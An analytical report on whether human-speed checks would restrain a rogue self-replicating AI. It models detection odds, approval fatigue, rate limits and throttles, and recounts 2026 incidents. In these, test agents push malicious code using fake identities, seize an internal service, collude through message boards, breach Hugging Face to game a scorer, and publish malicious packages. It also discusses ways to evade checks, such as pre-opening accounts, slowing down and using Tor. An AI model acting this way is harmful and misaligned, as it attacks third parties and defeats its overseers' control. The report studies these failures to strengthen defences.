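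Records can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from Epic, a hospital software company, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a useful warning has to come before that. The developers could not have discovered this mistake from their records, because the tool had learned it from them.

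Simulation has similar limits. In the discussion below his post *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of running a restaurant. He says language-model researchers would probably collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. He notes that this is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data don't exist. A simulated restaurant would teach an AI only as much about real customers as its builders understood.

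The argument for a slow rise applies poorly to hacking, because feedback comes quickly, as it did in Palisade's experiment, and an AI can practise in private. Much of the software on internet servers is free to download, so an AI could install the same program that a target runs on a machine it controls, and attack that machine thousands of times without anyone else seeing the attempts.

Practice of this kind prepares an AI less well for a defended network. The owner may have configured the software in unusual ways, and an intruder normally gets no message when it sets off an alarm. The AI would quickly learn how to get in, but it would learn how to stay unnoticed slowly, if at all. Still, getting in may be enough to steal computing power and start another copy.

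### How much would a very fast learner have to try?

Byrnes studies the possibility of AI that learns as the human brain does, which he expects would learn much faster than today's language models. He thinks such a system could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years, and perhaps much faster. He guesses that such AI is 5 to 25 years away. His forecast relies on a learning method that nobody has found yet, so it is weak evidence about the systems that could replicate now, but it is useful for testing whether slow feedback would restrain even a very capable AI.

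Byrnes argues that such an AI could quickly learn what it did not know at the start. He imagines a million fast copies of a brilliant scientist who have never come across cryptocurrency. They spend a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, which for them amounts to months or years of study, and end up knowing more than any human expert. The example suits his case because most knowledge about cryptocurrency is in text and code. But if the copies issued a new coin, they could not learn from a day's reading whether investors would trust it.

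One commenter similarly objected that an AI must at some point gather its own data in the outside world and deal with "the inevitable latencies of the real world". Byrnes agreed that an AI could not know things it had no way of finding out, but did not think this would slow it much. He described an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once, day and night, and publishes millions of papers a year. The commenter doubted that it could do such work covertly and suggested that people would notice the resources it had to hire.

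The commenter seems right about laboratories. Parallel experiments save time, but somebody has to provide the rooms, staff and materials, and hundreds of thousands of experiments would leave an enormous number of orders and contracts on record. A rogue AI trying to hide would have to run far fewer, so it would lose most of the speed that Byrnes describes.

Other comments are less decisive. One commenter argued that game-playing programs learned quickly because they lost almost nothing by failing and the rules always gave a clear score, advantages that most fields lack. They expected any technology that could free an AI from human supply chains to need at least a year of real-world experiments, but gave no calculation to support that estimate. Another commenter pointed out that even a perfect reasoner has to collect the evidence it reasons from.

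Byrnes also thinks an AI could become dangerous without laboratories. He expects a superintelligent one could earn or steal large sums within days or weeks, break into most of the world's computers, and get people to work for it by hiring, bribing, persuading or tricking them. Joseph Stalin gained control with only human intelligence, and Byrnes asks why an AI could not do the same. A commenter replied that Stalin waited a long time, already held a powerful office and built alliances that he later broke. The reply supports the claim that gaining power takes time, but it is weak evidence that containment would work, because Stalin's rivals watched him for years and failed to stop him.

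### Do AI systems still have to learn persuasion slowly?

If a rogue AI can rely on people to do its physical work, persuasion may be the skill it needs most. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the study in June and added a follow-up survey in September.

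In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of participants who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

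In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that an AI must learn every social skill through its own slow attempts. The models were already better than experts at this task when the experiments began. They benefited from other people's trials, because the researchers told them to use strategies that had worked best in earlier experiments. But those strategies are now public, so a rogue AI could read about them. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and developers can learn from those conversations long before any model goes rogue. Much of the slow learning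 may therefore happen openly, during ordinary product development, when nobody has a reason to be alarmed.

The debaters, by contrast, improved little with practice. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written instead. Their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

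The AI normally replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, which still left it as persuasive as very well-prepared humans. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was.

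Weak hardware could impose a similar limit. The television boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 294-word reply would take about 17 minutes and a 51-word reply about three. The small model on those boxes may also be less persuasive than the leading models in the experiments.

The experiments are less informative about lasting trust. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This would hardly matter to an AI that needed one password or one payment, but an accomplice who handles its bank account has to stay loyal for months. Nobody in the study faced a decision as big as becoming an accomplice. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive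 AI may still be unable to reach its targets if platforms verify who is sending messages.

### Would anyone notice a thousand attempts?

Suppose that a rogue AI makes 1,000 attempts to deceive people and that each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%

On average, five of the attempts would expose the AI. If it made 50 attempts a week over the earlier twenty weeks, the chance that it had been exposed at least once would pass 50% in the third week, with seventeen weeks of learning left. This is the strongest argument for the claim that an AI that learns slowly will be exposed.

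The more copies there are, the sooner the first exposure comes. It takes 200 attempts on average, which is 200 days for one copy making one attempt a day but two days for a hundred copies. But if a thousand copies each make an attempt on the same day, all the attempts will probably be over before anybody notices.

The 0.5% chance of exposure per attempt is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower for conversations. In the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied. The AI also seemed more human when it wrote short messages at human speed. A rogue AI might therefore slow itself down to avoid suspicion, even though this would make it less persuasive. At 0.05%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts exposed the AI would fall to 39%.

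The assumption that people notice each attempt independently of the others is just as doubtful. Copies of one model are likely to use the same methods, so people may notice all the attempts that use a given method or none of them. Each row below assumes 1,000 attempts, of which people notice five on average.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that people notice at least one |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent | 99% |
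| 50 methods, with 20 attempts each | 22% |
| Ten methods, with 100 attempts each | 5% |
| One method for all attempts | 0.5% |

If all 1,000 attempts used the same method, people would catch all of them in one case out of 200 and none in the rest. But shared habits help investigators once they find one attempt, because the clues that exposed it may lead them to the others.

The AI might also get better at hiding with practice. If its chance of exposure per attempt halved after every 50 attempts, the overall chance would be about 39%, even if the attempts were independent. But to improve, it would need to know which attempts had nearly gone wrong. Most people who distrust a message don't answer it, and the AI would have trouble telling them apart from people who never read it. Avoiding suspicion may therefore be one of the slower things for a rogue AI to learn.

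People who notice an attempt may also not recognise it as the work of a rogue AI. They will probably take a strange email for an ordinary scam, and many people delete such emails without telling anyone. Suppose an investigator needs three related reports to see a pattern. If everyone who notices an independent attempt reports it to the same office, the chance that the office receives at least three reports is 88%. If the reports are divided evenly among ten banks, email companies and police forces that don't share them, the chance that any one of them receives at least three is only about 13%. Sharing the reports would bring the chance back to 88%, even if people noticed no more attempts than before.

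## Frequent human checks and deliberate delays

Natural delays hardly restrain a rogue AI that is breaking into servers, but developers, cloud companies and banks can add delays of their own. This deliberate form of feedback at human speed can work in several ways:

- An approval makes the AI wait until a person agrees to an action.
- A rate limit caps how many actions the AI can take in a given time.
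- A waiting period postpones the effect of an action, as when a bank holds a large transfer for a day, so that somebody can cancel it.
- Staged access gives a new system or customer few permissions at first and more after a period without trouble.
- A reporting channel lets outsiders who notice something odd reach a person who can stop the system.

How well a check works depends on its density (how often it happens), its speed (how fast somebody responds) and its quality (how likely it is to catch misbehaviour). A manager who reads an AI's full log once a month may read it carefully, but far too seldom. Someone who clicks "approve" every ten seconds checks often but probably catches little. Even good complaints sent to a complaints address are of little use if nobody opens them for a week.

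### How much an AI can do between checks

If an AI takes r actions a second and a check comes every I seconds, it can take r × I actions before the next check. At ten actions a second with hourly checks, that is

10 × 3,600 = 36,000 actions

This assumes that the check always catches the problem and that somebody stops the AI at once. If the AI keeps working for d seconds while people decide what to do, it takes another r × d actions. If each check has only a chance q of catching the misbehaviour, it takes 1/q checks on average. An AI that starts misbehaving just after a check will then take, on average,

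n = r × (I/q + d)

actions before it stops. The table shows how the number changes for an AI that takes ten actions a second unless something limits it.

| Arrangement | Actions before the AI stops |
|---|---|
| Hourly checks | 36,000 |
| Hourly checks, but the decision takes half an hour | 54,000 |
| Hourly checks that catch the problem half the time | 72,000 |
| Checks every minute | 600 |
| Checks every minute that catch the problem 5% of the time | 12,000 |
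| Hourly checks and a limit of one action a minute | 60 |

The rate limit reduces the number most, but it also makes the AI 600 times slower at its ordinary work. More frequent checks don't slow the AI, but they take more of the reviewers' time. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action, approving every action this AI takes would occupy 300 people at once. With one reviewer, the AI would have to slow down to two actions a minute.

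A company could instead require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the last backup. If these make up one in 1,000 of an AI's 36,000 actions an hour, a single reviewer can spend 100 seconds on each of the 36 approvals. The other actions go ahead at full speed, and people can reverse them later if necessary.

This seems the best compromise, but somebody has to sort the actions correctly. If a model's weights are copied to a stranger's server, the developer can't delete the copy, even though copying a file looks reversible. To guard against replication, a company would have to hold back large outgoing transfers and any attempt to start a program on an outside machine.

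### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, proposed limiting how fast a computer could connect to other machines. An infected computer tried to contact as many different machines as it could, while a healthy one made fewer connections, mostly to machines it had contacted recently. Williamson's limit would therefore slow only connections to new machines.

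*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. The program keeps a list of up to five addresses the computer has recently contacted and treats each new request as follows.

1. If the address is on the list, the connection goes through at once.
2. If the address is new and the list has room, the connection also goes through, and the address joins the list.
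3. If the list is full, the request waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the program releases the request at the front of the queue, together with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

A computer can therefore contact its five most recent partners without limit, but only about one new machine a second. If a worm tries to contact r new machines a second, the queue grows by r − 1 requests a second and fills up after roughly 100 / (r − 1) seconds. At 20 a second, that is 5.3 seconds, close to the 5.44 seconds Twycross and Williamson measured. They tested the throttle on a harmless worm of their own and on two real ones, Nimda and Slammer.

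| Worm | Attempts a second | Time until the throttle blocked it | Connections it made first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

Ordinary users barely notice the throttle, because they seldom need more than one new connection a second. When they do, it delays the connection for a second or so and then lets it through. In preliminary trials at the company that invented the method, staff who tried the throttle on their own machines reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded office traffic through a simulated throttle, which flagged none of it as a worm. In a later discussion on the company's support forum, *Connection-rate filtering* (2014), a network administrator agreed that such limits worked well but recommended low settings at first,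 to avoid false alarms and "lots of unhappy users". They also advised against throttling certain central servers, which have to deal with many machines.

The throttle starts to delay connections before anyone knows whether the machine is infected. By contrast, Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004) point out in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* that a detector that waits for enough connection attempts to fail may identify an infection only after a fast worm has targeted thousands of other machines.

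A worm could avoid the block by contacting only one new machine a second, but this would slow its spread. In the earlier example of a worm like Code Red, an infected machine making ten random attempts a second found its first victim after about 20 minutes. At one attempt a second, it would need about three hours and 20 minutes, giving defenders ten times as long to find it.

The same limit would do little against Palisade's agents, which spent most of an hour on a single server and didn't need to contact many machines. A useful rate limit for AI agents would have to count something replication requires, such as newly rented machines or gigabytes sent to unfamiliar addresses.

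### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial exchanges have long experience with software that acts faster than its supervisors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Other sellers joined in, and there were too few buyers.

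At 2:45:28 the exchange, which belongs to CME Group, automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* explains that this "stop logic" is meant to interrupt a chain reaction. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011).

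The E-Mini reached its low for the day at the moment of the pause. Afterwards the selling eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to rise, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. The company had reason to praise its own safeguard, but an advisory committee to the regulators also thought it had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if the market was reacting to major news.

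The pause only partly repaired the market. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. The pause also applied only to the E-Mini. Buyers of individual shares disappeared at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny.

Few people can make a considered decision in five seconds, so other trading programs probably did much of the buying that followed. The pause worked because sales were setting off more sales, and a short interruption was enough to break that loop. An AI that is trying to copy itself would carry on after five seconds, so a pause would have to last until somebody had worked out what the AI was doing.

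### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2012, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August that year. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who missed one of eight servers while installing new trading software.

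That server still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old code on. Because of a change Knight made in 2005, the old code could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept trading after filling the 212 customer orders it received. In about 45 minutes it made over four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

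Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named it, but they did not usually review messages of this type, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. At the opening, senior employees noticed that one account was accumulating unexpected positions, but their monitoring screen had no alarms and didn't show the account's limits. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the fault while the software went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

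Knight's monitoring was frequent enough, because the screen was running all morning and people were looking at it, but the response was too slow. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, which had grown by around $2.5 million a second on average. The account where they accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. An automatic stop at that limit might have ended the episode within seconds, before anyone understood what was wrong.

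The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the system with those that had entered it. Such a comparison requires no knowledge of the fault. A developer running AI agents could similarly compare the computing power that employees have requested with the amount in use, and automatically stop any excess until a person explains it.

### An open-source maintainer turns down malicious code

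Unlike a faulty trading program, an AI agent may try to persuade people to leave it running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in July 2026 while testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

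In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but it has to be accepted by a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that another GitHub user publicly identified the malware. The agent then rewrote the history of its code, described the malicious part as an accident, and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The maintainer refused the change.

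With this check, the agent gained nothing from being fast, because nothing would happen until the maintainer said yes. The maintainer had only one proposed change to judge, whereas the whole test produced more than 212,000 messages (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person about 590 hours. The proposal was public, so an outsider could inspect it and object. It also helped that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment built for the purpose.

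One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, according to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. If the agent had been certain they were real, it might have behaved better or hidden its work more carefully.

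Mitchell reports that security specialists responded by warning about approvals that depend on one person's judgement. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of malicious changes would together catch 96%, if their misses were independent. But this agent was already inventing people who agreed with it, so a second approval adds protection only if the project knows who the second reviewer is and that person reads the code instead of relying on the first reviewer.

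AISI's general security monitoring caught the agent only because the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI has since decided to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and to require a reason each time it allows internet access.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

A maintainer may have to judge a few proposals a week, while programmers who work with an AI agent can receive hundreds of requests for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

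Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In a more informative test, which used dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

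In the formula above, a fall in q from 17% to 5% would lengthen the time to detection as much as making checks 3.4 times less frequent. A company that adds more approvals may therefore be less protected if the extra requests tire reviewers enough.

Reviewers who miss most dangerous commands can still catch an AI that needs many of them. If a reviewer has an independent 13.6% chance of stopping each of ten commands, the chance of stopping at least one is 77%. If the chance per command is 5%, this falls to 40%. But a reviewer who has stopped reading is likely to miss all ten, so the real chance is probably lower.

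Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual commands. That is plausible, but a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they noticed any danger. The figure shows that people are willing to say no when a decision seems to matter, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would recognise a harmful plan.

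Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study republished by The Greek Courier, new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching takes less effort, but the agent has already acted by the time the user objects, so it suits drafting a program better than making a payment or sending a file.

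Auto mode lets a classifier approve most actions in place of the user. On the published figures, this is much safer than asking a tired person, but the figures come from the company that sells the product, and an AI trying to avoid the classifier might choose less obvious commands than the ones in the test. Auto mode also removes the human delay, so if the classifier misses a dangerous command, the command runs immediately. A company could use a classifier for routine steps and a person for the few that nobody can undo. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once, but goes back to reviewing by hand when the agent's work affects other teams.

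### Lost work and competitors who skip the checks

Checks also reduce output. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, the proposed code changes that programmers submit for review, though part of the difference may be that customers who adopt a new feature early are more productive anyway. Frequent interruptions also give people a reason to remove the checks. Claude Code has long had a setting that turns off all requests for approval, and some users choose it to avoid the interruptions, although Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations.

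Competition also discourages delays, because a developer who makes its agents wait may lose customers to one who doesn't. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. US share trading has had such a rule since 2010, requiring every broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that prevent erroneous orders.

Knight was subject to this rule. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it, after mostly listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The staff had not considered what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, far less than the $460 million the firm had already lost. Knight's legal duty and strong financial incentive to prevent the accident had not been enough to stop it.

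An exchange can protect itself without relying on each broker's care. CME's pause applied to everyone who traded the E-Mini. Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014) reports that, after Knight's losses, Nasdaq planned a "kill switch" to cut off any member firm that broke preset limits. Banks, cloud companies and sites such as GitHub could similarly limit what AI agents do on their services, whichever developer made them. But these companies compete with one another too, and could lose customers if their limits are strict.

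### What an escaped copy would still meet

An escaped copy is no longer subject to its developer's approvals and rate limits. Twycross and Williamson tested how much protection the virus throttle gives when it covers only some machines. They released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 computers and repeated the test with throttles on different numbers of them. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same time and had not infected all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread.

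Partial coverage failed because the throttle stops a computer from infecting others but doesn't protect that computer, so unthrottled machines go on attacking everyone. Owners have only a weak reason to install it, because it would inconvenience them slightly and mainly benefit other people. A rogue AI with full control of a machine could switch off a throttle there. Twycross and Williamson's program could also run on the network equipment that connects the machine to the internet, where the AI would have more trouble switching it off.

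Checks by outsiders, like the maintainer's on GitHub, would still apply to an escaped copy, and a cloud company could add a waiting period. If every new customer had to wait seven days before renting an accelerator, the copy in the earlier example, which needs three days to save $24 for each successor, would start its first successor on day ten instead of day three. The original copy could keep saving during the wait, and the population would double about every 5.8 days instead of every three.

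An AI that planned ahead could avoid most of this delay by opening many accounts on the first day, before it had the money to use them. The first successor would still have to wait until day seven, but after that an account would be ready whenever a copy had saved $24. The cloud company could prevent this by starting the seven-day wait only after the customer had paid the deposit, but honest new customers would then have to pay it a week before starting work.

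## How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed, and who could act

Checks and delays help only if somebody notices trouble in time to stop it. In 2026 AI agents broke into several companies' systems during tests, and the developers published fairly detailed timelines, so some detection lags can be measured instead of assumed. None of these incidents involved sustained replication. The models ran on computers their developers had chosen, as they did in the UK institute's test, and the developers could end the runs. But the incidents are good evidence of how quickly people notice an AI intruder and respond.

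### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to a series of tests and training runs in which agents had been misusing an internal OpenAI service since the spring. The service, Artifactory, stores software packages so that agents in sealed-off environments can install them without using the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its training task left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own. By 26 May, agents had worked out how to reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden connections around that time, but the behaviour continued.

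On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

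It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While repairing it, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and blocked the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a different weakness to reach the internet through it again.

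Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act matters more here. On 27 June, people with the power to stop the test took about a day to learn that agents were misusing Artifactory, which is a short delay. But OpenAI says that even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board.

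### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them discovered a new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

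Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI thinks they attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were not trying to copy themselves.

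On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July (all times are UTC), agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential settings. At 16:07 they ran their first command inside the company's systems. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

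Hugging Face and OpenAI give different start dates for the attack because they counted different things. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 July at 02:28 and 13 July at 14:14. That count includes what the agents did in a third party's test environment, which they had taken over and used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face itself. The two timelines also differ by several hours on when the agents first ran commands on the third party's machine. 11 July is the fairer starting point for measuring how long the victim took to respond.

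Early on 12 July, before anyone had stopped the agents, a large share of their runs ended at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face then cut off the remaining agents. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's settings, and OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack.

### OpenAI finds out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

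At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. By then agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had:

- read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some belonging to the monitoring tool itself;
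- taken full control of the machine underneath their container, the sealed compartment in which a program runs;
- created another administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

Overnight, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the intruder Hugging Face had been looking for.

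Switching off the model took even longer: ten days passed between the alert and the last known shutdown, even though OpenAI controlled the machines and could search them freely. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version running, with little traffic. Finding inconspicuous copies on other people's machines would be much harder.

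### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

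In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. All four agents eventually recognised that the company was real, but none stopped because of it. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

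In the remaining run, a human-speed check delayed Claude Mythos 5's attempt to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It could not find a free number or raise the money for one, but it then found an email provider that did not require a phone number. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run it, and Claude had used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

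Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. The lag of at least twelve weeks came from not looking for the runs, which were evidently easy to find even though they made up only one run in 23,500. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000 would have given reviewers about 141 false alarms to read alongside the six real cases, a few days' work at most.

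### The lags compared

The table lists each episode separately, because some were noticed long before others and by different people.

| Episode | Began | Who noticed, and by what signal | Lag | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave one another notes | 12 May | An OpenAI team, which saw the notes and forbidden connections | About two weeks | Nothing at the time |
| OpenAI agents control Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI, from a network-scanning alert and then an outage | One day to the alert, nine days to the discovery of the administrator account | OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July |
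| OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, from its own security monitoring | Two to three days at most | Many runs ended for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| OpenAI agents back on the internet | 8 July | OpenAI, from an alert about unusual account activity | 11.5 days | OpenAI stopped the tests from 19 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations | April for the earliest | Anthropic, from a review of old runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | The runs had already ended |
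| Malicious package on PyPI | During one of those runs | PyPI, from automatic scanning | About an hour | PyPI removed the package |

The Hugging Face figure is an upper limit, because the company has said only, in a post published on a Thursday, that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The figure for the April incident is 12 weeks if it happened on the last day of the month and 16 weeks if it happened on the first.

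### Which signals worked

Compute records do not appear in the table. OpenAI had assigned the machines to the agents and expected long runs, so the agents' use of accelerators looked normal. Anthropic's runs were also authorised. The metering that cloud companies do for billing would have shown legitimate tests run by the right customer. These cases suggest that compute records would miss a rogue AI working inside an authorised job. The records might still help against replication, because a copy that rented its own machine would create a new account.

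Network monitoring did better and raised a correct alert on 27 June. Staff acted only after an outage, probably because they have to repair a broken service but can choose to ignore one that is behaving strangely. Intruders usually try not to break things, so defenders can't count on an outage as a second warning.

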